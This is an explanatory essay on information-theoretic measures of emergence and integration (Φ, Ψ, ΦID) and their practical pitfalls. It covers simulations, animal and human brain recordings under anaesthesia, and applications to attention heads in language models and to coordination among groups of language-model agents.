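In a standard model of flocking, each simulated bird moves towards its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids getting too close. Rosas and colleagues varied the strength of avoidance and used the centre of the flock as the macroscopic variable. With weak avoidance the birds circled steadily around a fixed centre, and with strong avoidance they scattered. Ψ was positive only at intermediate strengths, where the group looked most like a real flock.

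This matches intuition. Scattered birds probably have little collective behaviour to detect. But birds that circle together carry much of the same information, so a negative Ψ for them could mean either that emergence is absent or that redundancy has hidden it.

Researchers have since applied the test to people. Synch.Live, a game described in the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness' *List of Abstracts* (2023), asks a group to move like a flock without talking or touching. Lights on the players' headsets let a computer track them and calculate how emergent their movement is, and the game ends when the group passes a set value. Across 18 groups of ten, players in groups that succeeded felt more connected to one another than players in groups that failed (p = 0.037). The game shows that the calculation works on people's movement in real time. It is weaker evidence that Ψ measures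 emergence correctly, since groups that cooperate well might feel closer for many reasons.

### From simulations to real data

#### Gaussian formulas

For Gaussian variables, researchers can calculate mutual information from variances and correlations alone. This is fast, but it misses every relationship that doesn't show up as a correlation between two variables. For the two lamps that keep only their parity, neither lamp's current state is correlated with either lamp's next state, so the Gaussian formula gives a Φ of zero when the true value is 1 bit.

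In their comparison of the six measures, Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that real data, such as the activity of spiking neurons, often break the Gaussian assumption. Φ, stochastic interaction and causal density can then be estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points. When they wrote, there was no known way to calculate the other three measures for continuous data with an arbitrary distribution. Two of those, integrated synergy and Φ*, were among the three they recommended.

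#### Sample size

Reducing the data to on-off values removes the Gaussian assumption but requires long recordings. Eight on-off series have 256 possible joint states, and so 65,536 possible pairs of a present and a future state. Even if present and future are unrelated, some pairs will occur more often than others by chance, which adds false information to the estimate. With a million data points and equally common states, the false information is about 0.05 bits. With 100,000 points it is about half a bit, which could easily hide a real effect. The oscillator study kept about a million points per simulation, but few experiments have that many.

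Researchers commonly correct for bias by shuffling the time order of the data many times and recalculating the measure each time. Shuffling destroys any real link between past and future, so the average of the shuffled results estimates the bias, which they can subtract from the original value. The spread of the shuffled results shows how large a value chance alone could produce.

The measures assume that a system's statistics stay constant, which becomes less likely as the recording gets longer. A shorter recording, however, may miss states that the system rarely enters.

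#### Time step and partition

The value of Φ can depend on the time step. If two lamps swap states at every tick, Φ is 2 bits over one tick. Over two ticks, each lamp returns to its original state, so each lamp's future state can be predicted perfectly from its present state, and Φ is zero. In a simulation, the researcher knows how long an influence takes to travel, but in an experiment, the equipment's sampling rate may determine the time step. Spychala's software lets users vary the time lag, which makes this dependence easy to find.

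Most measures of integrated information require a search for the weakest division of the system. Eight nodes can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and into two or more groups in 4,139. Twenty nodes can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways. Comparing groups of unequal size also requires a correction factor, because a small group can share less information. These factors can make results jump after a tiny change in the settings.

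Mediano and colleagues avoided both problems in their comparison of the six measures by considering only the 35 ways to divide eight nodes into two groups of four. This was a sensible way to isolate the differences between the measures, but it means that their results describe versions that differ from the published definitions. They note that Φ became even more erratic when they allowed unequal groups. For larger systems, other researchers use the network's structure to pick out a few promising divisions, which makes the search feasible for hundreds of nodes.

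#### Redundancy in large systems

Ψ doesn't need a search over partitions, but it becomes less sensitive as a system grows. If the flock in the earlier example had three birds instead of ten, Ψ would be 0.1 and the test would detect emergence. Adding a fourth bird would lower Ψ to −0.2, although the centre would be just as emergent as before. A researcher comparing a small flock with a large one could easily mistake the drop in Ψ for a loss of emergence.

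The problem is worse in brains because many neurons carry overlapping information. This redundancy can drive the uncorrected measures below zero and hide any synergy. At the 2023 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, Hardik Rajpal and colleagues presented tests on simulated networks of spiking neurons that produce rhythms. They used integrated information decomposition to add the redundancy back step by step, and could then identify how network size, time delays and the balance between excitation and inhibition contributed to emergence.

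Sas and colleagues' corrections to Ψ address the same obstacle to using it on large systems. They can also raise the score of unconnected lamps, so anyone who uses a corrected Ψ should run it on a copy of the simulation with every connection set to zero, where a positive value cannot come from interaction between the parts.

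## Brain recordings and AI models

### Recordings from animals and people

Spychala wants her simulations to inform work on real data. She has not published an analysis of brain recordings that uses these measures, though other researchers have.

Rosas and colleagues tried Ψ on recordings of Japanese macaques performing a reaching task. An array of 64 electrodes recorded activity from the surface of the left hemisphere while a motion-capture system tracked the right wrist. They treated the electrodes as the parts and trained a statistical model to estimate the wrist's position from them at each moment. They used this estimate as the macroscopic variable V instead of the measured position, because the parts must determine V and 64 electrodes miss much of what moves an arm.

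On data held back from training, Ψ was 1.275 over a time step of 8 milliseconds. Γ, the most that V predicts about any single electrode, was only 0.049. By their definitions, the movement signal is emergent and may be largely decoupled from individual electrodes. Ψ stayed positive for time steps up to about 0.2 seconds.

Rosas and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the caution is justified. An arm moves smoothly, so a signal that tracks it changes little in 8 milliseconds and its current value predicts the next one well, which can be enough to make Ψ positive. Suppose 64 unconnected channels each follow a Gaussian series with a correlation of 0.99 between one step and the next, and V is their average. V carries 2.83 bits about its own future, while the amounts each channel carries about V's future add up to 0.71 bits. Ψ is then about 2.1 bits, although no channel influences another.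 In a simulation, you can check for this by cutting the connections. With a brain, the nearest substitute is artificial data that preserve each channel's own fluctuations but remove the links between channels.

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) needs no V, so it is easier to use on a brain that is not performing a task. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) used it to study anaesthesia in four species in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For every pair of brain regions they calculated the corrected Φ, which adds back redundancy, and averaged it over all pairs.

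| Species | Subjects | Anaesthetics | Corrected Φ under anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 15 | Sevoflurane | Lower |
| Macaques | 5 | Sevoflurane, propofol, ketamine | Lower with all three |
| Marmosets | 4 | Sevoflurane, propofol, isoflurane | Lower with all three |
| Mice | 43 | Halothane; medetomidine with isoflurane | Lower with halothane only |

Integrated information rose again when the human volunteers woke up. Anaesthetics also affect breathing, heart rate and blood vessels, any of which could change an MRI signal. The most useful result therefore comes from macaques that woke while still receiving the drug. Luppi and colleagues woke them by electrically stimulating the central thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and integrated information recovered, so the presence of the drug alone cannot explain the earlier fall. However, averaging over pairs of regions misses any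 information that exists only among three or more. The corrected Φ also combines synergy with transfer between regions, so a fall doesn't show which of them declined.

In a simulation of whole-brain activity, Mediano and colleagues gradually strengthened the coupling between regions. Near the setting where the model best matches recordings from awake people, the original Φ became sharply negative, while the corrected Φ peaked. A researcher using only the original formula might have concluded that integration collapses in a waking brain.

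They also found a case where transfer entropy, a familiar measure, suggests the wrong process. In 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than from heart rate to breathing. Most of this effect came from information that breath and heart carried only jointly and that then appeared in the heart alone. The part of ΦID for pure transfer did not differ significantly between the two directions, although the higher transfer entropy would usually be read as information moving from breath to heart.

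### Spychala's AI safety project

Spychala explored applying these ideas to AI during her part-time fellowship in 2024. Her half-hour talk at PIBBSS' online symposium was titled "Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence for AI safety". In a later review of the fellowship, PIBBSS described her project as a preliminary investigation of applying information-theoretic measures of emergence to AI safety evaluation, which means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. PIBBSS mentions no experiment or result, and links only to a video of her talk, though it links to a paper or written post for several other fellows.

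The project shows that she considered safety evaluation a possible use of the measures, but it is not evidence that they work for this purpose. The idea is appealing because a group of AI agents might do things that tests of each agent alone would miss.

### What measuring an AI model requires

A brain scan comes with regions and a timescale, but a researcher studying an AI model has to choose both. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that information decomposition should be the common standard for such claims, but acknowledge that the theory does not specify the parts, target, timescale or redundancy formula.

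The parts of a language model could be single artificial neurons, whole layers, attention heads (components that pick out relevant information from earlier text) or "experts" (subnetworks that each handle some of the input). In a group of models, each agent could be one part. The parity of two lamps stopped being emergent under a different choice of parts, so a result for attention heads may not hold for neurons.

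Time is harder. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes numbers through a stack of layers. A time step could be a layer, a token or an update during training:

- **Layers.** Φ compares each part with its own future, but a head in one layer has no obvious counterpart in the next. A single prompt also gives a single fixed path through the layers, so the variation that mutual information needs has to come from many prompts.
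- **Tokens.** The same heads are active at every token, which gives a natural time series. But the model can also consult all the earlier text, so the heads' current activity is not the system's complete state, as the theory of Rosas and colleagues assumes.
- **Training steps.** These suit questions about learning. One training run provides only one history, however, and repeating a large run is expensive.

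Computing Ψ also requires choosing a V, such as the model's error on a task. Riedl and Rosas point to recent work that trains a program to find a V with a high Ψ. Researchers then don't have to guess V, but an unrestricted search could return something like the parity of unconnected lamps.

Finally, the decomposition needs enough data and computing time. Riedl and Rosas put the limit for a full decomposition at about five variables. Researchers therefore usually study small groups of variables and combine the results, but a model with 1,000 attention heads still has 499,500 pairs to analyse.

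### Synergy inside language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads as the parts of a system and tokens as time steps. They gave their models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. For each token in a 100-token answer, they recorded the length of every head's output vector. For every pair of heads, they then calculated how much synergistic information stayed synergistic and how much redundant information stayed redundant. They ranked each head on both measures and subtracted one rank from the other.

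Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and also in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the parts analysed were experts instead of heads. Mediano and colleagues review a similar finding in human brains, where redundancy dominates in sensory and motor regions and synergy dominates in regions that combine information from several senses. Training seems to produce the pattern in language models. In public snapshots of Pythia-1B from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

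These are ranks within one model, so every model has a most synergistic quarter. The pattern shows where synergy is relatively high, but not whether one model has more synergy than another, which a safety evaluator would probably want to know.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that switching off attention heads in order of synergy changed the model's predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

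They also trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads and running each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, updating the synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g measures a difference relative to the spread between runs, so 5.0 means the advantage was very consistent, not that accuracy rose fivefold. When the model learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

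The interventions are much stronger evidence than the map of synergy alone. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the experiments may partly show that middle layers matter. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations. The measurements also leave out the direction of each head's output and the model's multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of its parameters.

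Anyone repeating the work would also need to check which redundancy formula it used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's original formula, whereas Riedl and Rosas say the same study used Barrett's minimum mutual information.

### Coordination among agents

Riedl applied Ψ itself to groups of language-model agents, in an experiment that Riedl and Rosas summarize. In each round, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers should add up to a hidden target. The agents aren't given the size of the group or one another's guesses, only whether the last total was too high or too low. V is the group's error, the gap between the total and the target.

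Some groups received only the basic instructions. In a second set, each agent had a persona, and in a third, the agents had both personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Ψ and the synergy between pairs of agents were both significantly above zero.

The rules of the game make a positive Ψ more likely, because the group's error determines the feedback, every agent reacts to that feedback, and no agent can work out the error from its own guess. The differences between the conditions are therefore more informative than a positive Ψ alone. A measure of how well three agents together predict what follows was indistinguishable from zero in the first two conditions but much higher when agents thought about one another (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Groups improved when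 their members both shared a goal and played different roles.

### What a high score means

The groups with only basic instructions had strong synergy but little coordination, so synergy does not measure how well agents work together. It need not indicate any ability. For example, ten lamps could switch on and off at random, except that the parity of the whole set (whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even) stays the same nine times out of ten. Ψ for the parity is 0.53 bits, but the lamps can do nothing useful or harmful.

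A low Ψ doesn't mean that a group of agents is harmless either. If a thousand copies of one agent all attacked the same website in the same way, their behaviour would be almost entirely redundant, and Ψ could be far below zero.

The word "emergent" adds to the confusion, because in machine learning an "emergent ability" usually means one that small models lack and larger models have, often with a sudden jump in performance as size increases. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

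Some of these jumps depend on how the model is scored. Suppose a model must get four digits right to earn any credit. It scores about 6% if it gets each digit right half the time, and about 81% if it gets each right 95% of the time. Steady progress on single digits can then look like a sudden jump. Krakauer and colleagues report that some jumps disappeared under more gradual scoring, although other researchers doubt that scoring explains all of them.

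By contrast, emergence as a relation between a whole and its parts requires no sudden change. You can calculate Ψ for a single model, so you can't tell from a positive value whether a larger model will suddenly acquire a new skill.

Riedl and Rosas's criterion is only partly independent of how one scores performance, although they count this independence as an advantage. The researcher still has to choose a target, and in the number game the main target was the group's error. Riedl also checked two other targets.

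Their better defence is that the measures make a claim of emergence precise enough to be proved wrong. They distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, showing that it has effects, controlling it and using it to predict something. On this view, researchers can use a high score to decide where to intervene next, as in the experiments on attention heads. This defence doesn't require synergy to be an ability, so it answers the complaint that synergy isn't one. For safety evaluation, though, the score would have to predict harmful behaviour that tests of the separate parts miss, and neither the attention-head study nor the number game covered harmful behaviour.

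The two meanings of "emergent" may still be connected. Riedl and Rosas predict that information in a network should shift abruptly from redundant to synergistic during "grokking", when a network that memorized its training examples long ago suddenly begins to solve new ones. They cite earlier work that partly supports this. If they are right, measuring synergy could help explain at least one kind of sudden jump in ability.
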